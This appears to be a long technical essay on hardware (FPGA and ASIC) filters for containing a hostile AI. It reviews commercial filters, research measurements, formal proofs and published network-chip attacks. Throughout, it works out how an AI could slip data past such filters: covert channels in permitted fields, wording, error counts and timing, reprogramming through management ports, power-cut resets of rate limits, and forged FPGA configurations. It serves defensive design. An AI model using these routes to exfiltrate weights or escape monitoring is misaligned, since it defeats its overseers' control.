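The release stage holds the message until every check has finished. If the circuit sent each byte as soon as it had checked it, the beginning of a bad message would leave before the circuit found the fault. The release stage is also a convenient place to limit the rate of messages and to write fixed values into fields the sender doesn't need to control. Some systems add a human reviewer here. Everfox, for example, sells an application in which people look at files before export, though a reviewer wouldn't see data hidden in the lowest bits of a picture.

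Operators reprogram the filter through a management path separate from its traffic. Macadam says that they can avoid visiting the device by putting this path on an out-of-band network, a separate network for administration that many data centres already have. This keeps the filter's traffic away from its programming pins, but it also lets computers on that network reprogram the filter, and a hostile AI may find a way to reach them. A cable that operators plug in only for updates would be safer.

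Logs are an easily overlooked route through a filter. Everfox's appliance can send log entries from the server on the less trusted side through the filter, so that administrators can collect all logs on the trusted side. The filter checks these entries like any other data. But an AI that has taken over the less trusted server can write whatever it likes in a log's text field, and an administrator or another AI will read it.

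### Errors and power loss

When a check fails, the circuit should erase the message and return to a known state. The design by Cliche and colleagues drops the data, clears its buffers and sets a signal so that software can arrange a resend. Everfox's filter drops the whole data stream. It keeps no log itself, so the servers on both sides record the fault. If the AI controls the server on its own side, only the other server's record can be trusted.

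Error reports can also leak information. If a monitoring screen outside the filter shows how many messages the filter dropped in the last minute, the AI can pass numbers to anyone who sees the screen by sending, for example, seven bad messages in one minute and three in the next. The operators need some warning of faults, but a single alarm that stays on until someone resets it leaks less than a constantly updated count.

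Most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power fails, because they store it in memory that needs power. When the power returns, the chip loads a fresh copy from a separate memory chip, and it can't pass messages until it has finished. The output stays silent throughout, as long as nothing else connects the two cables. Some ordinary network appliances contain a relay that connects the cables when the power fails, because their owners prefer unfiltered traffic to none, but a filter against a hostile AI must not have one.

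The separate memory chip belongs to the management path, because whoever can write to it decides which circuit the FPGA becomes at the next start. The designer also has to decide what happens to stored values when the power is cut. If a power cut clears the counter that limits how much data may leave per day, an AI that can cause power cuts gets a new allowance each time. It might cause them by making thousands of processors draw full power at once. A power supply shared by both sides could also carry signals past the filter. Dahlstrom and Taylor sell a version of their diode with a small computer on each side and isolated power supplies to prevent this.

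### Why the filter needs decrypted traffic

Most internet traffic is encrypted, so a filter can check a message's header and length but can't find the fields inside or check their values until something decrypts the data. In Everfox's appliance, the encrypted connection ends at the server on the sending side, which decrypts the data. A diagram in Becrypt's *AP-XD Technical Product Overview* (2026) lists decryption alongside checks of syntax and semantics.

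Dahlstrom and Taylor put the encryption in the same FPGA as the filter and keep the keys inside the chip. The circuit inspects and encrypts each outgoing message at the same time, and transmits the encrypted version only if the message passes inspection. It decrypts incoming messages before validating them.

Decrypting messages gives the filter fields it can check, but it also lets the filter's operator read any conversation between an AI and its customer. If decryption runs on an ordinary server, that server holds keys and readable messages, which makes it worth attacking.

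The AI can also encrypt data itself and put it in a permitted field. In a text field, it could encode a stolen file through slightly odd word choices. Even if the field is a number from 0 to 10,000, the AI can send encrypted data about 13 bits at a time, and no filter could distinguish those numbers from legitimate ones. The designer can make the fields so narrow and the messages so rare that little data gets out.

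Rebuilding a file also breaks its digital signature, because a signature matches only the exact bytes that the sender signed. Becrypt advertises that its appliance avoids modifying the data, so the receiver can still check the original signature. But this also preserves every free choice the sender made in the original bytes. Rebuilding seems better, since a signature from a hostile sender proves little.

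### A sixteen-byte message

A complete filter can be very small if the format is strict. Take a message of 16 bytes:

- one byte for the type, with two legal values
- two bytes for a sequence number, which must be one higher than in the last accepted message
- four bytes for an integer from 0 to 10,000
- nine bytes that must all be zero

Suppose the circuit reads eight bytes in each clock cycle. The first eight bytes contain the type, the sequence number, the integer and one of the zero bytes. The circuit checks all four at once with separate logic. The other eight bytes must be zero. The link also signals where each message ends, so the circuit can detect messages of the wrong length.

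| State | What arrives | What the circuit does | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Eight bytes that pass all four checks, with more to come | Holds them in a buffer | Half checked |
| Waiting | Anything else | Erases it | Dropping, or Waiting if the message has ended |
| Half checked | Eight zero bytes and the end of the message | Releases all 16 bytes and stores the new sequence number | Waiting |
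| Half checked | Anything else | Erases it and the buffer | Dropping, or Waiting if the message has ended |
| Dropping | Anything | Erases it | Waiting once the message has ended |

The circuit reads and checks a message in two clock cycles, which take 12.8 nanoseconds at 156.25 MHz. That clock rate corresponds to a link of 10 gigabits per second.

The circuit needs two bits to store which of its three states it is in, but two bits have four possible values. The designer should make the unused value lead to Dropping, in case an electrical fault produces it. The sequence number also has to return to 0 after 65,535, or the filter will block everything from then on.

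The sender can write to very little of the circuit's memory. The buffer holds eight bytes from the sender for one cycle, and then the circuit erases them or sends them out. The stored sequence number survives between messages, but the sender can only raise it by one each time. If a message gets lost on the cable before it reaches the filter, all later ones will have the wrong number, and the filter will drop them until the sender goes back to the missing number. On a strictly one-way link, the sender won't find out about the loss, so someone may have to reset the filter by hand.

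Even here, the designer can make mistakes. Computers often treat a four-byte number whose first bit is one as negative. If the integer check does this and tests only for numbers of at most 10,000, it will accept all 2,147,483,648 negative numbers. The receiver may also read the four bytes in the opposite order from the filter, as many processors do. It would then read a harmless 10,000 as 270,991,360.

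If everything works, the sender has about 14.3 free bits out of 128, with one in the type and about 13.3 in the integer, which has 10,001 legal values. The sender has no choice about the sequence number or the zero bytes.

Even at 14.3 bits per message, a terabyte of model weights could leak in about two hours if messages followed one another without a pause, because the circuit can pass 78 million of them per second. If the filter allows only one message per second, the same leak takes nearly 18,000 years. This limit requires an additional 28-bit counter for the clock cycles since the last release. The counter slows theft far more than all the format checks combined, which reduce the amount of data each message can carry by a factor of nearly nine.

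### Dahlstrom and Taylor's single-chip diode

Dahlstrom and Taylor describe a commercial device, a box with a single FPGA between two network ports. The rest of the circuit board only supplies power and conditions signals. Web Sensing, a small New Hampshire company to which Dahlstrom belongs, sells the device, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA funded the work.

The simplest version lets data out of a protected network and nothing in. The outbound circuit checks only the header of each message and passes only UDP, a simple protocol that doesn't need replies. It can start sending the rest of the message as soon as it has read the header. The inbound circuit drops everything. These rules also block the requests that computers on either side would normally use to find each other's hardware addresses, so an administrator has to enter the addresses by hand. The designers could let these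 requests through after checking them but say this would slightly increase the risk.

With UDP, the sender doesn't learn whether a file arrived. The company has patented a "turnstile" to solve this. The receiver sends an acknowledgement, the diode intercepts it, and separate logic creates a new acknowledgement for the sender. Dahlstrom and Taylor claim that this transfers no information from the receiving side to the sending side. This can't be strictly true, since the sender learns that the transfer succeeded. A hostile receiver could delay or withhold acknowledgements to send bits slowly back to the sender. This hardly matters when the diode protects a factory, but it would matter if the AI sat on the receiving side of a diode meant to let nothing out.

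The more advanced version lets an operator load different circuits, such as a parser or an encryption unit, into slots in the FPGA. To make a parser, engineers write the format's grammar, and software turns it into tables for a state machine with a stack. The grammar for JSON, a common text format for structured data, has about 325 rules and produces a machine with 689 states. These parsers check only syntax, so programmers have to write the value checks by hand in C, and a tool translates them into a circuit. Mistakes like the one with negative numbers are most likely in these hand-written checks.

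The operator loads new circuits through a third network port, which connects to fixed logic that manages the slots. There is therefore no processor to take over, and traffic on the other two ports doesn't pass through the management path. But a slot can also hold a plain wire that passes everything, so anyone who gains control of the third port may be able to switch off the filter without finding a flaw in it. The designers consider quick changes an advantage because operators can adapt the device to a new threat, but an operator who fears a superhuman hacker should probably leave that port unplugged.

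### The Data Validator

Cliche and colleagues, several of whom work for the same company, use a similar parser inside a single computer. Their chip combines ordinary processor cores with an FPGA. Two virtual machines (programs that each behave like a separate computer) run on different cores and exchange data only through memory blocks in the FPGA.

The Data Validator sits between two such blocks. It reads data from the first, runs it through a JSON parser and writes it to the second if it is valid. Another circuit, the Memory Guard, controls which core may read or write each block. It can also divert forbidden requests to a decoy block, so they seem to succeed.

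The parser starts as a formal grammar. Software converts the grammar into tables, compresses them and inserts them into a general parsing program in C++. A commercial tool then translates that program into FPGA logic. Engineers can use the same process for other formats without being experts in FPGA design, but they have to trust the tools, since a translation error would produce a circuit that doesn't match the grammar.

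A JSON string can hold any text, so a JSON parser alone would stop few messages that a hostile AI might want to send. The parser mainly protects the receiving program from malformed input.

The filter's position on the same chip as the processor is a bigger concern. The Memory Guard can identify which core sent a request, but not which program. It relies on a hypervisor, the software that manages the virtual machines, to keep each one on its own core. An AI that took over the hypervisor could run code on the receiver's core and wouldn't need to get anything past the parser. On chips of this kind, software on the processor side normally also loads the FPGA's configuration. The Data Validator has a mode for measurements that passes all data unchecked, and that setting has to be protected too. The paper claims that the two circuits stop malicious software on a processor from undermining the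 access rules. That seems right for software inside one virtual machine, but not for an attacker who controls the whole processor. Putting the filter in a separate box would be safer against a superhuman hacker.

### Everfox's High Speed Verifier

Everfox sells an appliance that follows the transform-and-verify pattern closely. It has a server on the less trusted side, a server on the more trusted side and the High Speed Verifier between them. The first server terminates all network protocols, takes the content apart and rewrites it in Everfox's own simple format. It also takes apart any files inside other files and removes embedded data it can't process. The verifier checks the result in FPGA logic, and the second server builds new content and opens a new connection. Each direction has its own circuit board.

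These descriptions come from the maker, Everfox, which claims that no software vulnerability can undermine the verifier's control and that the process leaves content completely free of malware. The first claim is plausible if "control" means only the check of the simple format. The design doesn't justify the second claim, because a valid record can still trigger a bug in the receiving program or persuade a person to do something foolish.

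According to the same brochure, the appliance's software doesn't look for malicious content or for extra data that someone may be smuggling out. Everfox presents this as a strength because the method doesn't depend on recognising an attack. The company offers separate products that connect to the appliance and search exports for forbidden information. That search would be the difficult part of filtering a hostile AI's messages, and the FPGA doesn't do it.

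In the first version of Everfox's device, changing the verifier's logic requires physical access. The second version has a cryptographically protected management interface, which is more convenient for a customer with many sites but adds a route of attack that the first version didn't have. If both versions were for sale, the older one would be better for a data centre with a hostile AI.

### Owl's filters and the support processor

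Owl Cyber Defense's FPGA filters come with two processors, and only the administrative processor can load a configuration file into the FPGA. Owl recommends isolating that processor from the traffic and says many installations disconnect it from all networks. If the FPGA accepts only signed files and the operators keep the signing key somewhere else, an attacker who takes over the administrative processor still can't change the circuit.

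The other processor, which Owl calls the support CPU, breaks each message into labelled fields. It also handles what Owl calls "complex, stateful conditions", meaning rules that depend on earlier messages. The FPGA then checks the fields against its policy and reassembles the message.

An attacker who takes over the support processor can't get a forbidden value through if the FPGA checks the value itself and builds the outgoing message from the fields it has checked. Rules that depend on earlier messages can be weaker. Suppose the filter should pass a reply only if somebody has asked a question. If the support processor keeps the list of questions, the attacker can add a fake one, and the FPGA can't detect it. That rule is then only as secure as a software firewall. A buyer should ask which rules the FPGA enforces alone, because "hardware-based filtering" may describe only some of them.

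### Choosing between an FPGA and an ASIC

All four of these designs use FPGAs, partly because they are easier to repair than ASICs. If engineers find that a filter wrongly accepts negative numbers, they can load a corrected circuit into an FPGA, but they would have to replace an ASIC. The same is true if the message format changes.

The other reason is cost. Macadam argues that the up-front cost of making a chip is too high for most security tasks and pays off only for features that almost every computer needs. Suppose an ASIC costs $2 million to design and set up for production, and then $10 per chip, while a suitable FPGA costs $200. At these invented prices, the ASIC becomes cheaper only after about 10,500 filters, and a data centre that sends all its traffic through one monitored connection needs only a handful.

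However, the same access that lets someone repair an FPGA filter also lets them sabotage it. An ASIC avoids this only if its rules are fixed too. If it loads its state table separately, it has a management path, as an FPGA does. Hidden changes made in the factory are also a risk, and they affect the two kinds of chip differently.

Some FPGAs can be programmed only once, because loading the circuit permanently changes connections inside the chip. With an ordinary FPGA, the designer can leave the programming pins unconnected and store the configuration in a memory chip that can't be rewritten. To repair the filter, a technician then has to open the box and swap a part. That would be a nuisance for a company with a thousand sites, but it seems well worth the trouble for one or two filters in front of a hostile AI, as long as the new part comes from people the AI can't influence.

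## Measurements and formal proofs of hardware filters

Engineers usually put packet filters into hardware to make them faster, so most of their experiments measure speed. Their designs also show which jobs they found too awkward for fixed logic and left to a processor. A hostile AI would probably attack those jobs first.

*Dynamic Silicon Firewall* (Laturnas, 2006) describes an early hardware filter, a firewall for a home computer's network card. A state machine on an FPGA stores the destination address of every outgoing packet in a 32-entry table and drops any incoming packet whose source isn't in the table. A small processor on the same FPGA removes old entries, so an address stays trusted for about three minutes.

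The filter relied heavily on the processor. The network software that Laturnas started with read several waiting packets at a time. Once the state machine had approved the first packet, the software would have accepted the others unchecked, so Laturnas rewrote it to read one packet at a time. The processor and the state machine also take turns controlling the network chip, and the state machine checks packets only during its own turns. Anyone who took over the processor could disable the filter by never giving up control of the chip. An AI behind this firewall wouldn't need to do that, because it could make any outside address trusted by sending a packet there.

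### Leaving the hard cases to a processor

*Achieving 100Gbps Intrusion Prevention on a Single Server* (Zhao, Sadok and colleagues, 2020) describes Pigasus, a system that searches traffic for known attacks. Pigasus checks 100 gigabits per second against more than 10,000 rules while tracking more than 100,000 connections, using one FPGA and an average of five processor cores. Snort, a widely used program for the same task, would handle only about 400 megabits per second on each core even if special hardware did part of its work instantly, so it would need about 250 cores to match that speed.

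The FPGA puts the pieces of each connection in order, then compares headers and searches for fixed strings. A blog summary, *Achieving 100Gbps intrusion prevention on a single server* (2020), explains how the designers fitted this into the chip's 16 megabytes of fast memory. Copying Snort's search method would have taken about 25 megabytes, but a series of increasingly strict filters takes only 2. The designers left regular expressions, which describe flexible text patterns, to the processor, because matching them on the FPGA would have used a lot of memory for little extra speed. About 5 percent of packets partially match a rule and go to the processor for a full check. According to reading notes on *Achieving 100Gbps Intrusion Prevention on a Single Server*, software on the processor then signals the FPGA to forward or drop the packet.

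A hostile sender can get packets into that 5 percent by including strings from the rules, so if the matching program has an exploitable bug, the sender can reach it. But an AI may not need such a bug, because Pigasus uses a blocklist, and an attack that matches none of the rules passes through the FPGA.

The FPGA's own logic isn't especially simple either. It keeps pieces that arrive out of order in linked lists, the data structure that Dullien's attacker exploited, though a sender would still need to find a design error that corrupts an address in the list. A sender can also reduce the FPGA's throughput by sending small packets. The FPGA can process 25 million in-order packets per second, which is enough for 100 gigabits per second if the packets are at least 500 bytes long, but only about 13 gigabits per second if they are 64 bytes long.

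*Rosebud* (2022), a framework for building such devices, includes a version of Pigasus's string matcher and a firewall with a large blocklist. Rosebud handles about 200 gigabits per second and adds 0.7 to 7 microseconds of delay. It places small processors inside the FPGA to direct the matching circuits, so software on the chip still handles packets.

In *The Case for Ultra High Speed Portable Network Security Filters*, Rivitti, Tulumello and Bianchi describe a method that spares engineers most of the hardware design. The engineer writes a filter in eBPF, a language for small programs that run in an operating system's kernel, and a compiler turns it into a circuit. They tested a basic firewall, a filter against floods of traffic, and the packet filter from Suricata, another program that detects attacks. The filters ran on an FPGA card in a server, and a second computer sent them 148 million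 64-byte packets per second, the most that a 100-gigabit link can carry.

All three filters kept up with the traffic. A packet took 1.0 to 1.3 microseconds to pass through the filter and the cables on both sides. Each filter used 6 to 7 percent of the chip's lookup tables, the small units that make up an FPGA's logic, and about 14 percent of its memory blocks. Rivitti and colleagues don't report how many rules the filters held, so these percentages are a poor guide to how much of the chip a large rule set would need.

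Only Suricata's first sorting step moved to the FPGA, and the server's processor still does the detailed inspection. Rivitti and colleagues argue that a filter on separate hardware can keep working after an attacker has taken over the server. However, they plugged the FPGA card into that same server. A server can usually load a new circuit into such a card, so an AI in control of the server might be able to replace the filter.

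### Removing hidden signals

*NetWarden* (Xing, Kang and Chen, 2020), the paper on covert channels that Cankaya and colleagues cite, describes a test in which an attacker with complete control of a server tried to smuggle out a 2,048-bit key. The attacker could hide bits in packet headers or in the time gaps between packets. A programmable switch between the server and the outside world was meant to remove the hidden bits.

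The switch eliminated the signals in three kinds of header field. It could only weaken the signal in a fourth, the receive window, in which a computer states how much more data it can accept. Overwriting this field with a small fixed value would remove the signal but slow the connection. The switch instead reduced the leak from 16 bits per packet to 2, so the attacker needed 1,024 packets to send the key instead of 128. At a million packets per second, a terabyte of model weights would leak through the remaining 2 bits in about 46 days.

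Signals in the gaps between packets take more work to disrupt. The switch chip measures the gaps and reports suspicious connections to an ordinary processor in the switch, which compares them statistically with normal traffic. If the processor finds a signal, a separate server delays the packets to scramble it. In the tests with this defence, the receiver read about half the bits correctly, no better than guessing. Without it, the receiver read almost all of them correctly when the attacker changed the gaps by more than 400 microseconds.

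NetWarden's switch chip added only 3 to 101 nanoseconds of delay and handled almost 100 gigabits per second on each port. The software was much slower. The server could buffer only 4.5 gigabits per second, and the system could accept 1,200 new connections per second. An attacker can overload these slower parts, so NetWarden closes connections when it detects signs of such an attack.

About 3,000 lines of C and Python run on the processors, compared with 2,500 lines for the switch chip. Xing and colleagues assume that nobody can compromise the device, and they don't try to stop secrets from being sent in the payload. Both choices would be risky with a hostile AI.

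Detection may be the weakest step. Li and Song (2026) found in *Evaluating and mitigating network covert channels in diverse traffic contexts* that existing detectors perform poorly when the application or the hidden signal changes, and that some raise many false alarms on harmless traffic. A filter in front of a hostile AI could avoid this problem by sending all packets at fixed intervals, suspicious or not. That would waste bandwidth, but the processor would no longer have to identify which connections to disrupt.

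### Checks without a processor

*A High-Throughput FPGA Architecture for Real-Time TCP-SYN Scan Detection* (Saeed, Fahad and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that looks for packets from programs that scan networks for vulnerable computers. It checks packets without using a processor. Some scanning programs leave a recognisable pattern. Masscan, for example, sets a packet's sequence number equal to its destination address so that it can recognise replies without keeping a list of the computers it has contacted. A circuit can detect this by comparing two 32-bit fields.

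The design checks 18 such patterns at once on a 10-gigabit-per-second link. It gives a result 10 nanoseconds after the end of the header and uses 0.5 percent of the chip's lookup tables, most of them for the standard network interface. Adding patterns uses more of the chip but doesn't add delay.

Saeed and colleagues tested the circuit for eight hours on a copy of a university department's traffic. It flagged 113 packets, and a software version of the same rules flagged the same 113. The researchers call this zero false positives and zero false negatives, but the test shows only that the circuit and the software agree, and both will make the same mistake if a rule is wrong.

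Some of the figures look odd. The reported total of 172.8 million packets comes to exactly 6,000 per second, so it may be an estimate. All 396,528 requests to open a connection had the shortest possible header, although ordinary operating systems nearly always add options that make it longer. This may be because the circuit ignores requests with longer headers. A scanner could then escape detection by adding an option.

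The circuit detects scans but doesn't block them. An allowlist could use the same kind of logic to pass only messages that match one of its patterns. The result suggests that a header check without a processor can be fast and use very little of an FPGA.

*FSNIC* (2026) describes a classifier trained to tell attacks from normal traffic and then turned into fixed logic that fits in 846 lookup tables. Its speed figures come from simulation and design tools, not from a working network card. The classifier missed 1.5 percent of the attacks in one public data set and 7.1 percent in another. These miss rates may be acceptable against ordinary criminals, but an AI that could test its traffic against a copy of the classifier would look for attacks that get through and use only those.

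Cliche and colleagues' Data Validator, which checks JSON messages between two virtual machines, does a harder job than a header check and is much slower. They tested it with messages of up to 1,472 bytes, nested up to 15 levels deep, and ran each test ten times. With the chip's logic running at 100 MHz, the link carried about 10 megabits per second. Checking reduced throughput by at most 28 percent and added at most 407 microseconds of delay. They report some other delays as 2 to 3.5 nanoseconds, which makes sense only if they meant milliseconds.

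Ten megabits per second is a thousandth of the scan detector's speed, but it's enough to carry a terabyte of weights out in about nine days. A bigger limitation is that the speed tests used only valid JSON, so they measure how fast the checker passes good messages but not whether it stops bad ones. Cliche and colleagues call the design "formally verifiable", meaning that it could be proved correct, but they don't report a proof.

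### Testing and proving a small filter

The filter for 16-byte messages described earlier is small enough to use as an example for comparing ways of checking a circuit. One of its rules is that a four-byte integer must be between 0 and 10,000. Suppose an engineer makes a mistake and the circuit also accepts 10,001.

Random testing will probably miss this error. There are about 4.3 billion possible integers, so a billion random tests have only a 21 percent chance of including 10,001. An experienced tester would try that value deliberately because errors often occur at limits, but deliberate tests catch only the mistakes that the tester thinks of.

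Exhaustive testing will find an error in how the filter handles the integer, because the real chip can go through every possible value in 55 seconds at 78 million messages per second. But if someone left a debugging shortcut in the circuit that accepts one secret pattern in the nine bytes that must be zero, trying every pattern would take 1.9 million years.

A proof can find the shortcut because it doesn't try patterns one by one. In this case, the engineer wants to prove that the circuit releases only valid messages. The argument depends on a claim about the "half checked" state: whenever the circuit is in that state, its buffer holds eight bytes that have passed the first four checks. The proof has three steps:

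1. The circuit starts in the "waiting" state, so the claim holds at the beginning.
2. The circuit can enter "half checked" only from "waiting", and only when eight bytes pass all four checks. It stores those bytes in the buffer at the same moment. It then leaves the state in the next clock cycle, whatever arrives. The claim therefore remains true after every cycle.
3. The circuit releases a message only from "half checked", and only if the next eight bytes are zero and the message ends there. Every message it releases is therefore valid.

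A solver program can check each step against the circuit. The circuit has 82 bits of memory and 65 bits of input, so a single clock cycle can happen in 2^147 ways, a 45-digit number. The solver treats the bits as unknowns and searches for a combination that breaks the claim or releases an invalid message. The debugging shortcut would show up as such a combination.

The theorem that the circuit releases only valid messages would also hold for a circuit that drops everything, so the engineer needs a second theorem that valid messages get through. Neither theorem rules out a receiver that reads the four bytes in the opposite order, because the model doesn't include the receiver. An AI could also signal through the timing of its valid messages, and the proof would still be correct.

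### From a specification to a circuit

In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (2021), Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues proved that a complete small network device is correct. The device switches a lamp on or off when it receives a suitable packet. Their specification describes which sequences of signals the processor may exchange with the network chip and the lamp switch.

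The proof shows that the program and its driver produce only permitted sequences, whatever packets arrive. It also shows that the compiler translates the program faithfully into machine instructions, and that the processor's design carries out those instructions correctly. Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified all of this as one theorem. If the theorem's assumptions hold, no packet can make the device run an attacker's code.

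But the theorem relies on several things that nobody proved:

- The specification has to describe what the owner really wants.
- The separate network chip has to behave as the model says.
- The tools that turn the processor's design into an FPGA configuration have to work correctly.
- The FPGA has to behave like the circuit in that configuration, and Coq must not accept a false proof.

The lamp controller runs a program on a processor, so it isn't a hardware filter, but the evidence that packets can't subvert it is better than the published evidence for the Data Validator. An unproved circuit isn't necessarily safer than a proved program on a proved processor. For a format as simple as the 16-byte message, it would be better to prove the circuit itself, because no program, compiler or processor would be involved.

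Proofs can also show that the tables in a switch match a filter's description. In *Leapfrog*, Doenges, Kappé and colleagues (2022) built a tool that can prove automatically that two packet parsers accept exactly the same packets. It works on a model of parsers written in P4, a language for programming switches. They used it to check the output of another group's compiler, which turns parsers into tables for switch hardware. When this check succeeds, the operator doesn't have to trust the compiler for that parser, but still has to trust the switch chip. Any mistake in the original parser will also appear in the tables.

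### When correct source code produces a wrong circuit

Synthesis tools, which turn a circuit description into a circuit, can introduce errors. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools*, Herklotz and Wickerson (2020) ran random but valid circuit descriptions through four such tools and checked whether the resulting circuits matched the descriptions. Three of the tools, including Xilinx's Vivado, sometimes produced a circuit that behaved differently from its description, while the tests found no such error in Quartus Prime. Herklotz and Wickerson reported 11 bugs to the tools' makers, who had fixed six by publication.

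Tools that turn ordinary C programs into circuits do more translation between source and hardware, which leaves more room for errors. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of High-Level Synthesis Tools* (Herklotz, Du and colleagues, 2021) tested four of them with 6,700 random programs. Of these programs, 1,191 made at least one tool fail, and all four tools could produce wrong circuits. The failures came from at least eight bugs. One of the tools was Vivado HLS, the predecessor of the tool that Cliche and colleagues used to build the Data Validator.

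Random programs contain combinations that engineers rarely write, so these failure rates don't apply to normal designs. But a single wrong comparison can let forbidden messages through a filter. If a tool dropped the highest bit of the integer in the 16-byte message, the circuit would accept 2,147,483,648 as zero. An engineer couldn't find this mistake by reading the source code, because the tool introduced it.

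A hostile AI with the source code and the same tools could search for such errors offline, but the defenders can search first. They can use a solver to compare the finished circuit with its source, then test the real chip with every value of each short field. Macadam's idea of putting independent filters in a row would also help if engineers built each filter with a different company's tools and chips.

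### Attackers who adapt

Pigasus did well in speed tests but was still vulnerable to deliberate overload. An attacker can send a small number of packets that take unusually long to process, causing other people's packets to be lost. Two years after publishing Pigasus, some of its designers addressed this problem in *SurgeProtector* (Atre, Sadok and colleagues, 2022) by changing the order in which the system handles packets, so that slow ones hold up fewer others. Under simulated attack, the improved system lost 90 to 99 percent less innocent traffic than the original.

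The original speed figures were accurate for the traffic the designers used, but an attacker can choose different traffic. The results for NetWarden and the scan detector are limited in the same way, because NetWarden was tested on covert channels its designers already knew about, and the scan detector looked for 18 known patterns.

Measurements can show how fast a filter is on given traffic, and a proof can show that a circuit follows its specification for every input. Neither can show that a filter will resist an attacker who looks for mistakes in the specification or for effects that the proof doesn't model. A more informative experiment would be to give skilled hackers and the best available AI models the filter's source code, a copy of the device and several months to get a forbidden message through. If they failed, that would be good evidence that the filter resists attackers of their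 ability, but much weaker evidence that it resists a more capable AI.

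## What attack research on FPGAs and ASICs has found

Published attacks on chips are a partial substitute for such an experiment. Most target switches, routers and general-purpose FPGAs rather than message filters, so the access the attackers needed matters more here than the damage they did. An AI behind a filter can send messages from the start, but it would need a mistake by the operators or help from people to reach the filter's management path, its suppliers or the room where it is installed.

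### Messages that network chips misread

Engineers call a packet a frame when it travels over Ethernet. A frame begins with addresses and a number that identifies the type of content that follows. Extra headers can come before the content, such as a label that assigns the frame to one of several virtual networks on the same cable. A sender can stack these headers in rarely used combinations.

CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, warns in *L2 network security controls can be bypassed using VLAN 0 stacking* that stacked headers can get past filters in switches, routers and operating systems. *Hiding Malicious Packets Behind LLC SNAP Header* (2023), a network engineer's blog post, describes a frame in wireless network format that arrives on an ordinary cable. Most operating systems unpack the layers and read the message, but most forwarding chips aren't designed for this arrangement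 and can't find the content. A switch may then fail to recognise a message that it should block, and the computer behind it accepts the message.

Some of the affected filters are meant to stop a computer from posing as the network's router. Rapid7 (2022) recommends newer software for the affected Arista and Cisco equipment, so the makers could repair this flaw without replacing chips. The flaw was harmful because the devices passed frames they couldn't read. A strict allowlist filter drops such frames because no rule permits an unfamiliar stack of headers.

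Receivers can also differ in where they detect the start of a frame. A sender transmits a short run of identical bytes and then a one-byte start marker before the addresses. Barisani and Bianco (2013), in *Fully arbitrary 802.3 packet injection*, tested how seven devices handle errors in these bytes. None required the run to be the correct length. A Cisco switch accepted frames with a slightly wrong marker, while an Intel network card discarded them before they reached the operating system. If operators use such a card to record a copy of the traffic, frames with the wrong marker can reach their destination without being recorded.

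An AI on an ordinary server can't send these frames, because the network card writes the marker and even a modified driver can't change it. To send them, Barisani and Bianco had to program their own transmitter on a cheap development board. An FPGA on a network card, like the one in *LiHA*, might give an AI the same control if the AI could load its own circuit. A filter can protect the equipment beyond it by building a new frame for every message it releases, because the filter's own transmitter then writes the marker.

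Barisani and Bianco also found a fault in a Marvell switch chip. When a frame had a wrong marker and contained a second complete frame, the chip picked one of the two at random. They attribute this to a race condition, in which the outcome depends on tiny differences in timing. A table of states and inputs wouldn't reveal such a fault. It seems to have been harmless in this chip, because it occurred before the chip decided where to send the frame. If the same fault occurred in a filter after it had approved a frame, the filter might release a different frame that it had never checked.

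### Frames hidden inside frames

A nested frame can get past even a filter that works perfectly. The attacker puts a forbidden frame in the payload of a permitted one, and the filter reads the outer frame and passes it. If the outer frame's start marker is then lost or damaged on the next cable, the receiver keeps looking, finds the marker in the payload, and treats the inner frame as the message.

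Barisani and Bianco did this by unplugging and reconnecting a cable at a switch between the sender and the target, which worked about 90 percent of the time. Restarting a switch had the same effect. They called the conditions for the attack extremely narrow and presented it partly for entertainment.

*Bypassing Firewalls and NATs By Exploiting Packet-in-Packet Attacks in Ethernet* (Seri, Vishnepolsky and Yusepovsky, 2020) argues that the attack is more practical than that. Its version, EtherOops, relies on ordinary bit errors in copper cables. The attacker sends nested frames as fast as possible and waits for an error to corrupt a marker. A single checksum at the end has to be valid for both frames, so the attacker also has to know the outer frame's headers in advance, including hardware addresses inside the target's network. An attacker who knows the headers can make the checksum valid for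 both frames, because Ethernet's checksum guards against accidents rather than forgery.

Seri and colleagues expect an attack to take hours and deliver just one frame. One frame can be enough to take over a device with a known flaw, or to make computers look up internet addresses on the attacker's server. According to Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Cyberattack risk detected in faulty unshielded Ethernet cables*, the attack can succeed within minutes on cables with frequent errors. Armis, the researchers' own company, acknowledges in its announcement *EtherOops* (2020) that the attack is complicated.

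Good cables slow the attack. A receiver that checked the length of the run before the marker would also reject most nested frames, but Seri and colleagues found no network card that does this. The owner of a finished card usually can't add the check, but an engineer who builds the receiver in an FPGA can include it.

A hostile AI could try the same trick against the outside network. The filter can make this impossible by leaving no room for an inner frame. An Ethernet header is 14 bytes long, but the sender of the 16-byte message described earlier can choose only about 14 bits. A rate limit also helps. If the right bit error occurs once in 10 billion frames, the attacker has to wait about three hours at a million frames per second, but more than 300 years at one frame per second.

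All of these attacks are cases of evasion, because none changed a chip's logic or made a chip run the attacker's instructions. This is only modest evidence for the theory that errors in fixed logic have a narrow range of results, because hackers have spent less effort on hardware than on software.

### Starbleed and the circuit that loads the configuration

An FPGA filter is more vulnerable to attacks on its configuration than to attacks through the traffic it filters. FPGA makers added encryption to stop anyone from reading the configuration file or replacing it with a forgery. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Critical “Starbleed” vulnerability in FPGA chips identified* (2020) reported that researchers had broken this protection on Xilinx's 7-Series chips and the older Virtex-6.

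These products were widely sold. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2021) cites figures that put Xilinx's share of the FPGA market at half, and the 7-Series' share of Xilinx's revenue at about 35 percent.

The configuration engine, a small fixed circuit in the chip, decrypts the file and executes commands in it before checking that the file is genuine. An altered file fails the check, but by then the engine has already exposed a piece of the decrypted contents. Ender and colleagues could therefore use the chip to decrypt its own configuration piece by piece. The key for the authenticity check was also inside the encrypted file, so anyone who broke the encryption could forge a file that the chip would accept.

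Reading the whole configuration of a mid-sized chip took 3 hours and 42 minutes. Estimates for other models range from 18 minutes to more than 26 hours. Forging a complete replacement takes about the same amount of time again, or less time if the attacker changes only part of the circuit.

The chip has to reset repeatedly during the attack, so a filter would stop passing messages for hours and the operators should notice. An AI could avoid this by doing the slow work on another chip that holds the same key. The real filter would then need only one restart with the forged file. Each filter should therefore have its own key, but Ender and colleagues warn that manufacturers are tempted to use one key for a whole product line because it makes keys easier to manage.

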